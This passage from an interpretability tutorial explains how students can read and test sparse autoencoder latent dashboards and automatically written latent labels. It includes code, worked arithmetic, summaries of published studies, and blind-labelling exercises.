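Once an SAE passes those checks, a student can use a latent's dashboard to try to work out what the latent responds to. The label and top activating examples often suggest a simpler pattern than the latent actually follows. ARENA has students compute the dashboard's panels themselves, which makes it easier to see what each one leaves out.

The exercise is in set 1.3.3, which was numbered 1.3.2 until ARENA moved its circuits material to a separate set in 2026. In arena-in-12-weeks, the exercise is the core of the week on SAEs, and students are expected to finish with a hypothesis such as "this latent fires on bridge names".

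### What each panel computes

Apart from the label, the main panels need only the latent's decoder direction and its activation on every token of a fixed text sample. The program below continues the one from the previous section and assumes that `passages` is a table of token numbers, with one 128-token passage per row.

```python
import torch

i = 1234                          # the latent to study
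rows = []
for batch in passages.split(32):
    _, cache = lm.run_with_cache(batch, names_filter=hook)
    rows.append(sae.encode(cache[hook])[:, 1:, i].detach().cpu())
a = torch.cat(rows)               # passages × 127 activations

density = (a > 0).float().mean()
top = a.max(dim=1).values.topk(20).indices
band = torch.ceil(5 * a / a.max())     # 0 = silent, 5 = strongest
effects = sae.W_dec[i] @ lm.W_U        # one number per output token
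effects = effects - effects.median()
```

For the *top activating examples*, the program finds the latent's highest value in each passage and keeps the 20 passages where that value is largest. If it ranked single tokens instead, one passage that repeats a word could fill the whole list.

For the *interval examples*, the program divides the range from zero to the maximum activation into five equal bands, and the student draws a few tokens at random from each. Bricken and colleagues used eleven evenly spaced levels, because many neurons with several meanings appear to have only one when a reader looks at the top examples alone.

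The *activation histogram* shows how many tokens activate the latent at each strength. Like the *activation density*, it is only reliable if the sample is large enough. For one latent of a Llama 3.3 70B SAE, Neuronpedia lists a sample of 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens, or 1.28 million tokens, from a collection of chat conversations. A latent with a density of 0.001% would fire about 13 times in that sample, too few for a histogram. A student who runs the program on 2,000 passages would also see too few firings, about 25, from a latent with a density of 0.01%.

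The *logit effects* can be computed from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. At its last step, a model multiplies the residual vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a score, or logit, for every token it could output next. Multiplying the latent's direction by the same matrix gives the latent's direct effect on each score. For the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the worked encoding and a vocabulary of three tokens, with unembedding columns (1, 2) for "bridge", (2, −1) for "river" and (−1, 0) for "the", the effects are 2.2, 0.4 and −0.6. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between effects matter. Bricken and colleagues therefore shift the effects to give them a median of zero, which turns these three into 1.8, 0 and −1.0. If the SAE was trained on an MLP's hidden layer, the latent's direction must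 first be multiplied by the MLP's output weights.

Students tend to read too far down the list of promoted tokens. One GPT-2 small latent on Neuronpedia, labeled "references to intervals and their variations", raises "intervals" by 1.26 and "interval" by 1.18, but "periods" by only 0.75 and "arella" and "gratification" by about 0.7. At the bottom of the list, "son" has −0.77 and "ongyang" −0.75. Those negative effects look like noise, so there is no reason to interpret a positive effect of 0.7 either. For a similar latent at another layer, Neuronpedia lists 3.73 for "interval", 3.70 for "intervals" and 1.38 for "increments", while the lowest value is −0.74. Several more tokens in this list are clearly above the noise, including "elapsed" and "duration", which suggest time, although one of the latent's labels mentions "statistical intervals and probability distributions". The logit effects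 don't show whether the latent is about statistics or about gaps of any kind.

Logit effects can also overstate a latent's influence. Bricken and colleagues note that the effects may be too small to matter once multiplied by real activations, that the latent may fire only where other latents make the promoted tokens very unlikely, or that the approximation of layer normalisation may be poor. They ruled out these problems for their own one-layer model, where a latent affects the output almost entirely through its direct path. In GPT-2 small, ten more layers process the vector after Bloom's layer 2 SAE reads it, and logit effects don't account for those layers.

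In *live testing*, a zero on the expected word does not always mean the interpretation is wrong. Bricken and colleagues describe a latent for Arabic script that usually fires only on the last token of a character that spans several tokens, and a latent for DNA sequences that may miss the first few tokens of a sequence. Short test sentences can also fail because they lack context. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) reports that many latents stopped firing on their own activating examples after the researchers cut the text to ten tokens on either side. Students should first paste in a full passage from the dashboard and check that they get the listed activation.

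### How 20 examples can mislead

Suppose a latent has a density of 0.1%, so it fires on 10,000 of 10 million tokens. A dashboard's 20 top examples are then 0.2% of its firings, and they are the strongest ones. If an interpretation of the latent fits 95% of the strongest tenth of the firings and 30% of the rest, it fits 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 30% = 36.5% overall.

| Activation, as a share of the maximum | Firings | Firings that fit the reading | Share that fit |
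|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 60–80% | 300 | 300 | 100% |
| 40–60% | 600 | 550 | 92% |
| 20–40% | 2,000 | 1,300 | 65% |
| 0–20% | 7,000 | 1,400 | 20% |

All 20 top examples fit. A student who samples equally from the five bands and averages the results gets 75%, because the 100 strongest firings then count as much as the 7,000 weakest. Weighting each band by its number of firings gives the correct share of firings that fit, 36.5%. Weighting each firing by its strength, estimated as the middle of its band, gives 58%.

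The last figure has a reasonable defence. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most because they change the model's predictions most. This follows almost directly in a one-layer model, but they concede that they have only heuristic arguments for larger models. Instead of choosing between the figures, a student can report the share for each band along with the band's size.

Sampling equally from each activation band is still the best way to find where a reading breaks down. But estimating the share of all firings that fit the reading takes more snippets from the weakest band. If that band holds 70% of the firings and 20% of those fit, sampling six snippets from it gives the overall estimate a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Sampling twenty reduces the error to about 6 points.

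### Neuron 221 and other illusions

Before SAEs became popular, researchers knew that top examples could mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked for meaningful neurons in BERT, a 2018 Google language model. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model, took one 768-number vector per sentence, and ranked the sentences by their value on a single coordinate.

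The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 suggested a clear but different concept in each dataset. Among Quora questions, they were about the meaning of a song. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase.

Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top activating or randomly selected. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top activating sentences for neurons, but in only 4 of 29 sets of randomly selected sentences. However, they also both found one in 27 of 33 sets of top activating sentences for randomly chosen directions. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of sentences.

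A latent's top examples can share a consistent theme even when its direction has no meaning in the model. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours, and neighbours usually have something in common.

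These results show that finding a theme is weak evidence. They don't show that SAE latents change meaning between collections as neuron 221 did, because a BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, whereas a latent is zero on nearly all tokens. Students can run the same control by replacing the latent's activations in the program with the dot product of each activation vector and a random direction, then trying to name a theme in the top 20 passages. They can also compute a latent's top examples on a second kind of text, since a dashboard usually draws on only one.

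As a control, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the trained model's weights and trained an SAE on the resulting model's activations. Many of its latents fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and the researchers could not interpret most of the others. A dashboard on which every example highlights the same word may therefore reflect the input text more than anything the model learned.

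### Weak activations

To check whether interpretations hold below the top examples, Bricken and colleagues had one team member score 412 activation intervals from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The rubric covered his confidence in an explanation and how well the examples and logit effects matched it. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Intervals with stronger activations matched the overall interpretation better than those with weaker ones.

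Their Arabic latent gives the clearest figures, because a computer can recognise the script without human judgment. Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, rising to 98% when the activation is above 5 and falling to 25% when the latent is barely active. Even 25% is about 190 times the 0.13% share of Arabic script among all tokens, so weak activations can carry information even when most of them are on other text.

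Bricken and colleagues suggest that a latent may fire weakly on text unrelated to its main meaning because its direction lies at a slight angle to the feature researchers want it to capture. Overlap with unrelated features would have a similar effect. Suppose a latent fires when its input exceeds 2, and an unrelated feature's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the latent's. When that feature is present at strength 10, it adds 3 to the latent's input, which is enough to make the latent fire weakly.

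Weaker firings may also have their own meaning. *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, a 2026 study of language-model neurons, reports that even the neurons most strongly tied to one concept respond to others, and that the activations for each concept tend to fall in ranges that overlap little. SAE latents may not follow the same pattern, but if the middle band of a latent's examples has its own clear theme, the student should write a second reading for that band rather than dismiss it as noise.

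### Firing wrongly and staying silent

A reading can fail because the latent fires on text that doesn't fit it, or because the latent doesn't fire on text that does. Bricken and colleagues use *specificity* for the share of a latent's firings that fit the reading, and *sensitivity* for the share of fitting text on which the latent fires. The Arabic latent has high specificity, but it failed to fire on the Arabic prefix "al-" ("the") in five of the random examples they inspected. In each case another Arabic latent fired instead.

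Neither top examples nor interval examples can show where a latent stays silent, because both consist entirely of firings. Random text is little better. In the example above, the reading fits 3,650 of the 10,000 firings. If the latent fails to fire on another 3,650 tokens that fit, they make up about one in 2,700 of the 9.99 million silent tokens. A student could read hundreds of random tokens without finding any.

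The density on the dashboard gives a quick check that needs no new text. Let $d$ be the latent's density, $q$ the share of tokens that fit the reading, $p$ the specificity and $s$ the sensitivity. The tokens that both fit the reading and make the latent fire are a share $pd$ of all tokens, and also a share $sq$, so

$$p\,d = s\,q.$$

Neither $p$ nor $s$ can exceed 1, so sensitivity is at most $d/q$ and specificity at most $q/d$. The first "interval" latent above has a density of 0.010%, and another of its labels is "numerical intervals or measurements". A student can estimate the share of tokens that measurements take up by counting them in a few pages of text. If that share is 0.1%, the latent can respond to at most a tenth of them, and the label would be far too broad, however well it fits the examples.

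To check whether a latent fires on text that doesn't fit its written interpretation, one student draws tokens at random from each activation band, mixes in similar-looking tokens on which the latent doesn't fire, and removes the activation values. A partner then marks which snippets fit the interpretation. The values are hidden because anyone who knows that a latent fired on a snippet will look for a reason. In the BERT study, at least one of the two annotators saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets.

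To check whether a latent misses text it should fire on, a student can ask someone who has seen only the written interpretation to write ten new passages that fit it, then count how many make the latent fire. When the interpretation is about a word, searching a large text for every occurrence is more thorough. If the latent fires on 240 of 400 occurrences of "interval", its sensitivity to the word is 60%.

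A low count can mean that the latent is unreliable or that the reading is too broad, and Tian and colleagues designed their method to tell these apart. They gave a language model 15 of a latent's activating examples, without any description, and asked for ten similar passages. A latent's sensitivity was the share of these on which it fired. Human judges rated 79% of 62 passages on which a latent did not fire as indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83% of passages on which it did. So most of the misses were failures of the latent. Students can also compare each failed passage with the dashboard examples. If it looks like them, the latent is unreliable, and if it doesn't, the reading is too broad.

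Most latents did well in that study. Its main test used the million-latent Gemma Scope SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with high automated interpretability scores, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. Each latent was tested on only ten passages, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A latent that fires on 70% of suitable text would score half or less about 15% of the time, though it would almost never score a fifth or less. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. A larger SAE may offer more specific latents, but students should expect them to miss more of the text they should fire on.

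These figures are probably optimistic. Tian and colleagues dropped latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples in 2 million tokens or that often stopped firing when the text was shortened. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they drew from the million-latent SAE remained. The excluded latents include the rare and context-dependent ones that students are likely to find hardest to read. A very weak firing also counted as a success in the test.

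When a latent disagrees with a test for its concept, sometimes the test is wrong. Bricken and colleagues compared their DNA latent with a simple rule that recognised strings made of the letters A, T, C and G. In all but two of the cases where the two disagreed, the latent was firing on real DNA text that the rule missed, for example because the string contained a space. Students should read the text before counting a disagreement against a latent.

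### Choosing which latents to show

Reading one latent carefully reveals little about the others. Even if only one in a hundred latents in one of Bloom's SAEs had a very clear dashboard, there would be about 246 to choose from. arena-in-12-weeks warns that a latent can look meaningful because someone cherry-picked the examples, but it also calls a latent that looks "far more human-readable than you expected" the best outcome of the session. Students who follow that advice will look for such a latent and omit the ones they passed over from their report. The guide's preparatory exercise is better because students have to find one latent that looks semantic, one that looks syntactic and one that they cannot explain.

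On 1 April 2024, a group of SAE researchers parodied careless interpretation of latents in a post that claimed to present "randomly selected" ones. One latent supposedly fired on events that *The Simpsons* had predicted. Its top examples included humanity's first contact with aliens in 2025, and the researchers promised to watch the news instead of counting it as a miss. For another latent, they rounded the activations to four levels, read them as Morse code, and found a plea to be let out of a box. They interpreted a third by lengthening its DNA snippets until they could identify the source as a particular variety of rat. The jokes exaggerate real mistakes, such as excusing a counterexample, choosing how to decode the data after seeing it, and adjusting the display until a pattern appears.

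A random sample of latents requires drawing their indices before anyone opens a dashboard. For Bloom's SAE, `torch.randint(24576, (10,))` with a seed set by the instructor gives ten latents, and the student reports on all of them, including any that never fire or make no sense. Research samples often leave some latents out. Bricken and colleagues say that they cherry-picked their Arabic, DNA, base64 and Hebrew latents for being easy to analyse, and their website lets readers sort the full set at random. But before estimating how interpretable a typical latent was, they excluded 168 latents that never fired and 292 that fired on less than one token in a million, together 11% of the SAE's latents.

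A student studying humour can't use a random sample, because ten random latents are unlikely to include any about jokes. Deliberate selection is fine if the student states how many latents they opened and why they kept the ones they discuss.

### A reading procedure

The tests for wrong firing and silence need a reading to test. Students can arrive at one in this order:

1. Record the latent's identifying details, along with the source and size of the text sample. Multiply the density by the sample size to get the number of firings.
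2. Split the passages into two halves and set one aside. Without looking at the label, read snippets from every activation band of the other half, then write down a first reading.
3. Compute the top examples on a second kind of text, such as fiction or code, and revise the reading if they don't fit.
4. Compare the logit effects with the reading, and ignore promoted tokens whose effects are no larger than those of the meaningless tokens at the negative end.
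5. Estimate how often the reading applies to ordinary text and use the density to check whether the latent could cover it.
6. Read the automated label, and note any disagreement with your own reading.
7. Write the final reading as a hypothesis, with numbers that would show it to be wrong, before opening the reserved half or writing any test passages.

For the first "interval" latent, the hypothesis might be: "This latent fires on the words 'interval' and 'intervals' in any sense. In the reserved passages, at least 80% of its firings will be on those words. It will fire in at least eight of ten new sentences that contain one of them, including three about the interval in a play, and in at most one of ten sentences about gaps or ranges without either word." If the latent fires in the other seven sentences but none of the three about plays, the hypothesis fails because it required eight. The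 student can narrow the hypothesis to intervals of time or measurement, but needs new sentences to test it.

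## Testing automatically written labels

Students look at the automated label only at step 6 of the reading procedure, when they already have a first reading to compare it with. If the two disagree, the weight to give the disagreement depends on where the label came from. A language model, usually called the *explainer*, wrote it from a small sample of the latent's data. Neuronpedia holds so many labels that a student may be the first person to check a particular one.

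### How an explainer model produces a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe an open-source pipeline from the research group EleutherAI in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they chose 40 passages of 32 tokens, put double angle brackets around the tokens on which it fired, and listed the strength of each firing after the passage. They then prompted Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to describe concisely what the passages had in common. They also allowed it to leave out uninformative examples, so a label may fit most of the 40 passages and ignore the rest without any sign of this.

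One latent fired on phrases such as "will return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat". Llama's description begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million latents this way costs $200.

Labels written from the passages with the strongest activations were concise and specific but missed many weaker firings, which is the top-example bias from the previous section. Labels written from passages across the whole activation range covered more firings but were sometimes too broad to be useful. One published label begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which fits almost any noun. It scored 0.68 and 0.56 on two tests in which guessing scores 0.5. Other latents fire too rarely to label. In an SAE with about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the latents never fired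 in the 10 million tokens, and 30% fired no more than 200 times.

Neuronpedia calls the name of each of its recipes an *explanation type*. The page for *np_max-act-logits* describes it as an attempt to copy the method Anthropic used for its attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how latents influence one another. The explainer receives 24 tokens around the latent's strongest activation, the token at the peak, and the ten output tokens with the highest logit effects. The labels are often a single word, such as "adjust" or "bleed".

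An automatically written label can change completely when only the explainer model changes. For latent 1 in the 16,384-latent layer 0 SAE of Gemma 2 2B, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con" and GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech". Both labels appear beside a snippet about a study population that was "non-consecutively included", so Gemini named a piece of a word and GPT-4.1 nano named the topic. For a GPT-2 small latent, OpenAI's o3 returned "3 – TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS mostly photography terms → photo captions". This label includes the model's working notes, which suggest that it relied more on the tokens the latent promotes than on the text.

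Neither recipe includes text that does not activate the latent. O'Neill, Ye and colleagues (2024) included such text in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on embeddings of research-paper abstracts, where each embedding is a single vector summarising a whole text. They gave their explainer the five abstracts that activated a latent most strongly and random abstracts that did not activate it, and asked it to name a topic found only in the first group. This rules out descriptions such as "scientific writing", which would fit both groups.

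### Labels based on a latent's effect on the output

A label can also describe what a latent makes the model write. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives the example of a latent whose activating examples suggest "competitive business news" and whose promoted tokens suggest "war". Together they suggest the use of war words in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

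They tested two ways of producing output-based labels. For *VocabProj*, they computed the logit effects from the weights, much as a dashboard does, and gave the explainer 50 tokens from each end of the list. For *TokenChange*, they ran the model on 32 random prompts with the latent set to a high value, averaged the change in each token's logit, and passed on 20 tokens from each end. Each recipe leaves something out:

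| Recipe | What the explainer receives | What it does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | 40 passages of 32 tokens, with firing tokens marked and strengths listed | silent text, logit effects, longer context |
| Neuronpedia, `np_max-act-logits` | 24 tokens around the peak, the peak token, the 10 most promoted tokens | silent text, suppressed tokens, longer context |
| O'Neill and colleagues | the 5 strongest texts and some random silent ones | weaker firings, effects on the output |
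| VocabProj | the most promoted and most suppressed tokens, from the weights | any text at all |
| TokenChange | the most raised and most lowered tokens, from running the model | text on which the latent fires |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the labeling recipes on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small. In an input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used the label to write five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The label passed if the latent's average activation was higher on the first five. In an output test, the researchers turned up the latent while the model wrote 12 short texts, then did the same with two random latents. A judge model had to pick the set that matched the label, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

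Labels based on activating examples usually did better on the input test, and output-based labels usually did better on the output test, with the largest gaps at 15 to 30 points. Combining all three kinds of evidence gave the best results overall. Even so, the judge picked the right set only about 66% of the time for residual-stream latents and 45–50% for MLP latents. The input test is lenient because even a tiny difference in average activation counts as a pass. VocabProj did worse on the output test in early layers, where logit effects are least reliable.

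The researchers also compared the input label and the VocabProj label of 100 Gemma Scope latents, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 latents and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 46, the VocabProj label was either more general than the input label or described a different side of the latent. When a student's reading disagrees with a label, it can help to check which kind of label it is, since the reading and the label may correctly describe different things.

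Output-based labels can be written even for latents with no activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took latents that had never fired in Neuronpedia's sample and tried prompts built from their output tokens and labels. These prompts activated 62% of the latents in residual-stream SAEs and 9.1% of those in MLP SAEs. About three quarters of the successes came from a two-token prompt, made up of the beginning-of-sequence token and one other. A density of zero on a dashboard therefore means only that the latent did not fire in that sample. But a latent that fires only on such unusual prompts may have no role in ordinary text.

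### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Researchers score a label by giving it to a second model, the *scorer*, and measuring how well the scorer can predict the latent's activity from the label alone.

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced *simulation* in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL. The scorer receives the label and a text and predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual activations. Suppose a latent's activations on "The interval between trains" are 0, 8, 0 and 0, and the scorer predicts 0, 9, 4 and 1. The correlation is 0.91, even though the scorer predicted 4 for "between", where the latent did not fire.

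Simulation is expensive because the scorer must produce a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues therefore turned scoring into yes-or-no questions. In *detection*, the scorer reads whole passages and decides which ones fit the label. In *fuzzing*, it reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. For a latent that fires on "interval", "the «interval» between trains" is marked correctly and "the interval between «trains»" is marked incorrectly. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, scoring 100,000 latents cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $18,700 for token-by-token simulation.

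A label can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, or the reverse. For example, a latent might fire on the word "the", but only in legal contracts. With the label "the word 'the'", a scorer would mark fuzzing examples perfectly but do little better than chance on detection, since nearly every passage where the latent doesn't fire also contains "the". The label "legal contracts" would do well on detection and poorly on fuzzing. Students who see a large gap between the two scores can check whether the label leaves out a context or a word.

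Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 labels against 700 passages. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the human ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. These scores can separate good labels from bad ones on average, but with correlations of this size, the score for any one latent can still be misleading.

The score also depends on the prompts, the scorer and the sample of passages, so two scores are comparable only if these match. For instance, with the simulation prompt in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), the scorer gives one number per text, while other prompts call for one per token.

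### A good score for a rare latent

*Semantic Regexes* (2025), a study of more structured labels, follows Neuronpedia's implementation of the detection test, using 50 passages on which the latent fires and 50 random ones, each 32 tokens long. If the latent is silent on all the random passages, and a label fits 45 of the firing passages and 10 of the random ones, the label is right on 90% of the first group and 80% of the second. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the two, is 85%. Many researchers instead report AUROC, the chance that the scorer ranks a random firing passage above a random silent one. When the scorer answers only yes or no, the two measures are equal.

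The test has equal numbers of firing and silent passages, but real text does not. If the latent fires in 0.1% of passages, a million passages contain 1,000 on which it fires and 999,000 on which it is silent. The label fits 90% of the firing passages, or 900, and 20% of the silent ones, or 199,800. The latent therefore fires in only 900 of the 200,700 passages that fit the label, or about 0.45%. In the previous section's terms, the label has a specificity of 90% and a sensitivity of 0.45%, so it describes the latent's firings fairly well but predicts them poorly.

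Even if the label fits none of the 50 silent passages, it could plausibly fit as many as 6% of all silent passages, and then the latent would fire on only about 1.5% of the passages that fit. For the latent to fire on half of them, the label would have to fit fewer than one silent passage in a thousand, which a sample of 50 cannot establish. Students learn more from looking for text that fits the label and checking whether the latent fires on it.

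A student who uses a dashboard's density in this arithmetic can get the wrong answer, because that density is a share of tokens, while the example uses a share of passages. A latent that fires in 0.1% of 32-token passages could have a token density anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.1%, depending on how many tokens it fires on in each passage.

### Labels tested on new text

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues ran this kind of test on the labels published by Bills and colleagues. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6% by GPT-4's own measure. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and wrote a sentence containing each one. The researchers also collected sentences on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 decide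 whether the firing words fitted the label. They checked the data by hand and found more than 95% of the sentences valid.

The neurons fired on 64% of the sentences written to fit their labels, and 50% of the firings fitted the label. Huang and colleagues call these figures precision and recall respectively, because they treat the label as the predictor. The previous section called them sensitivity and specificity. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The simulation score did not help identify the better labels within this group, since its correlation with the combined accuracy was −0.1.

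Huang and colleagues explain how a poor label can get a high score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The score comes from ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. The first five all contain "2000", so the scorer will make a mistake only if "2001" appears in one of the random texts. If "2001" occurs in 0.1% of texts, the chance of that is about 0.5%, so this half-wrong label will almost always get a perfect score.

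Intervening on neurons chosen by their labels affected the model's answers about as much as intervening on randomly chosen ones, except for neurons linked to numbers. GPT-2 XL's neurons are often polysemantic, so SAE latents may do better on all these measures, and explainer models have improved since 2023. The scoring problem also applies to latents, though, because many of them activate as rarely as the year 2001 appears in text.

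*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested labels for 120 SAE and transcoder latents, ten from each of four layers in each of three models. It compared Neuronpedia's method with a procedure in which GPT-5 proposes several descriptions, writes sentences to test them, and uses the resulting activations to accept, revise or reject each one. GPT-5 also wrote the labels for Neuronpedia's method, so the two methods differ mainly in the testing.

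Averaged over the twelve layers, the correlation between simulated and actual activations was 0.64 for Neuronpedia's method and 0.71 for SAGE. The gap was much larger when a model wrote new sentences from the labels, with 30% of sentences from Neuronpedia-style labels activating the latent strongly, compared with 59% for SAGE. Han and colleagues counted a sentence as a success only if it reached half the maximum activation in the latent's top ten examples, so some of the failures were probably weak activations. The figures for single layers are rough because each covers ten latents. Still, the Neuronpedia averages show that a label can predict activations on existing text fairly well and be a poor guide for writing new text that activates the latent.

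The extra testing showed that one Neuronpedia-style label was too broad. The label, for a Qwen3-4B latent, described English negative contractions with "n't". The latent had zero activation on "won't" and "don't", and further tests showed that it responded only to "can't". A student could have found this with four test sentences. SAGE's labels are harder to read, however. Its final description of the same latent mentions punctuation and newline robustness and "occasional spillover", and a student would have to turn it into plain predictions before testing it.

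Some labels are too vague to test. Huang and colleagues point out that the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to", which has no clear boundary.

### How many labels are right, and the effect of reading them first

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimated how many labels in one SAE were right. They collected three labels for each of the 16,384 latents in a layer 31 SAE for Gemma 2 9B, from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and a small Gemini model. Three interpretability researchers then judged a selection of latents, and a classifier extended each researcher's judgments to the rest. By this method, the labels described 45% to 51% of the latents well. For another 43% to 46%, the researchers attributed the problem to the SAE, because the activating examples had no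 coherent pattern.

These percentages are based on few human judgments. The researchers assigned final categories to only 88, 85 and 106 latents by hand, and they usually took less than a minute to decide whether a label was adequate. To check the results, a member of Kim and colleagues' team worked with Claude Opus 4.8 to build a reference set of 233 latents. On a scale from 0 to 1 that averages accuracy over the five categories, the hand-assigned judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's only 0.23 to 0.29. The broad finding that a large share of labels fail is more reliable than the exact figures. A rule based on label scores alone did worse in one important respect, classing 58% of the patternless latents as well explained.

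The study also gives a reason to hide labels from students until they have read the activating examples. Two of the researchers looked at the examples first and then at the labels. The third began with a summary of the labels, looked in the examples for the concept it named, and later had to reverse three judgments. For one latent summarized as "missing", the researcher found few matching examples and rejected the labels, then noticed that the examples expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted". One person's three mistakes are weak evidence, but the effect is familiar, and having students read the examples first takes no extra work.

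### Latents from random transformers

Even an accurate label may not describe anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE, and the researchers scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing.

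In the largest model, the label scores for trained and random versions overlapped at every layer Heap and colleagues tested. Explained variance, one of the three checks on a loaded SAE, was also similar in many cases. Loss recovered is uninformative here, because a random model predicts badly with or without an SAE. As a control, Heap and colleagues ran a trained model but replaced each token's starting vector with fresh random numbers every time the token occurred. The label scores then fell to about chance.

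The control suggests how a random model can produce latents with good labels. A token such as "nature" always has the same starting vector, and random layers don't erase that regularity. An SAE can therefore devote a latent to "nature", an explainer can label it "the word 'nature'", and a scorer can use that label to mark the right tokens, even though the model has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues saw many single-token latents of this kind when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model.

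Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. Using the entropy of the tokens on which a latent fires, they found a difference that the label scores had missed. In trained models, latents in later layers respond to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random models, latents tend to stay tied to one token or a few. A student can compute this entropy for the latent from the previous section's program:

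```python
ids = passages[top, 1:].flatten().cpu()
w = a[top].flatten()
total = torch.zeros(lm.cfg.d_vocab).index_add_(0, ids, w)
p = total[total > 0] / total.sum()
entropy = -(p * p.log()).sum()
```

`p` is the share of the latent's total activation on each distinct token. A latent that fires only on " interval" has an entropy of 0. If 60% of its activation is on " interval" and 40% on " intervals", the entropy is 0.67, and a latent that spreads its activation evenly over 20 tokens has an entropy of ln 20, or 3.0. Spelling variants count as separate tokens, so a latent for one word can have a higher entropy than a student expects. If a latent has a low entropy, an SAE trained on a random model could have produced a similar one, so its label is poor evidence that the model has a concept, even if the label is correct.

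Other results support a narrower finding than the title suggests. Bricken and colleagues found that label scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones, and Heap and colleagues saw a gap in the smallest Pythia models that narrowed as the models grew. An earlier study of chess-playing models found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones, perhaps because useful chess concepts don't correspond to single rare tokens as many language concepts do. The comparison by Heap and colleagues also covers only one model family and averages over 100 latents per SAE, so it doesn't show whether a random model has any latents as good as the best ones in a trained model.

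Testing a label against what a latent does may separate real latents from random ones better than testing it against when the latent fires. Paulo and colleagues turned latents up and measured how well their labels predicted the text the model then wrote. Latents from a trained SAE scored clearly higher than those from an SAE with random weights. That baseline is easier to beat than the one Heap and colleagues used, because an untrained SAE has not learned even the identity of tokens.

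### What labels are good for

These studies are not a reason to do without labels. No team of people could read a million latents, and a student looking for latents about humour needs a place to start. For a search, a label only needs to bring the right dashboards to the top of the list, and a wrong one wastes a minute of reading. The next section covers how to search and what a search by label misses.

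Labels are also a good source of hypotheses. Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Llama 3.1 70B scored about as well as human-written ones, so a student shouldn't assume that their own reading is better. A label based on output tokens can suggest an effect that the activating examples don't show. When two labels disagree, a student can write sentences that fit only one of them. If the labels are "con" and "science/tech", the student could try "The mayor served two non-consecutive terms", which contains "con" but isn't about science, and a sentence about telescopes that doesn't contain "con". If the latent fires on neither, both labels are wrong or incomplete.

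### A blind-labelling exercise

The exercise works best in pairs, with one student preparing the material and the other reading it.

1. The first student picks a latent and copies snippets from every activation band, along with the logit effects, onto a sheet without the label. Reading these off the program's output is safer than using the web page, where the label is at the top.
2. The second student writes a one-sentence reading and says what would count as an exception.
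3. The first student reveals the label, with its explanation type and the name of the explainer model. Both copy it down word for word.
4. Together they write sentences on which the two descriptions make opposite predictions, with equal numbers that fit only the label and only the reading. They add one sentence that fits both and one that fits neither.
5. They write down the predictions and the activation that will count as firing, then run the sentences, ignoring the beginning-of-sequence token.
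6. They record every result, including those that fit neither description, and revise the reading. The revised reading needs new sentences.

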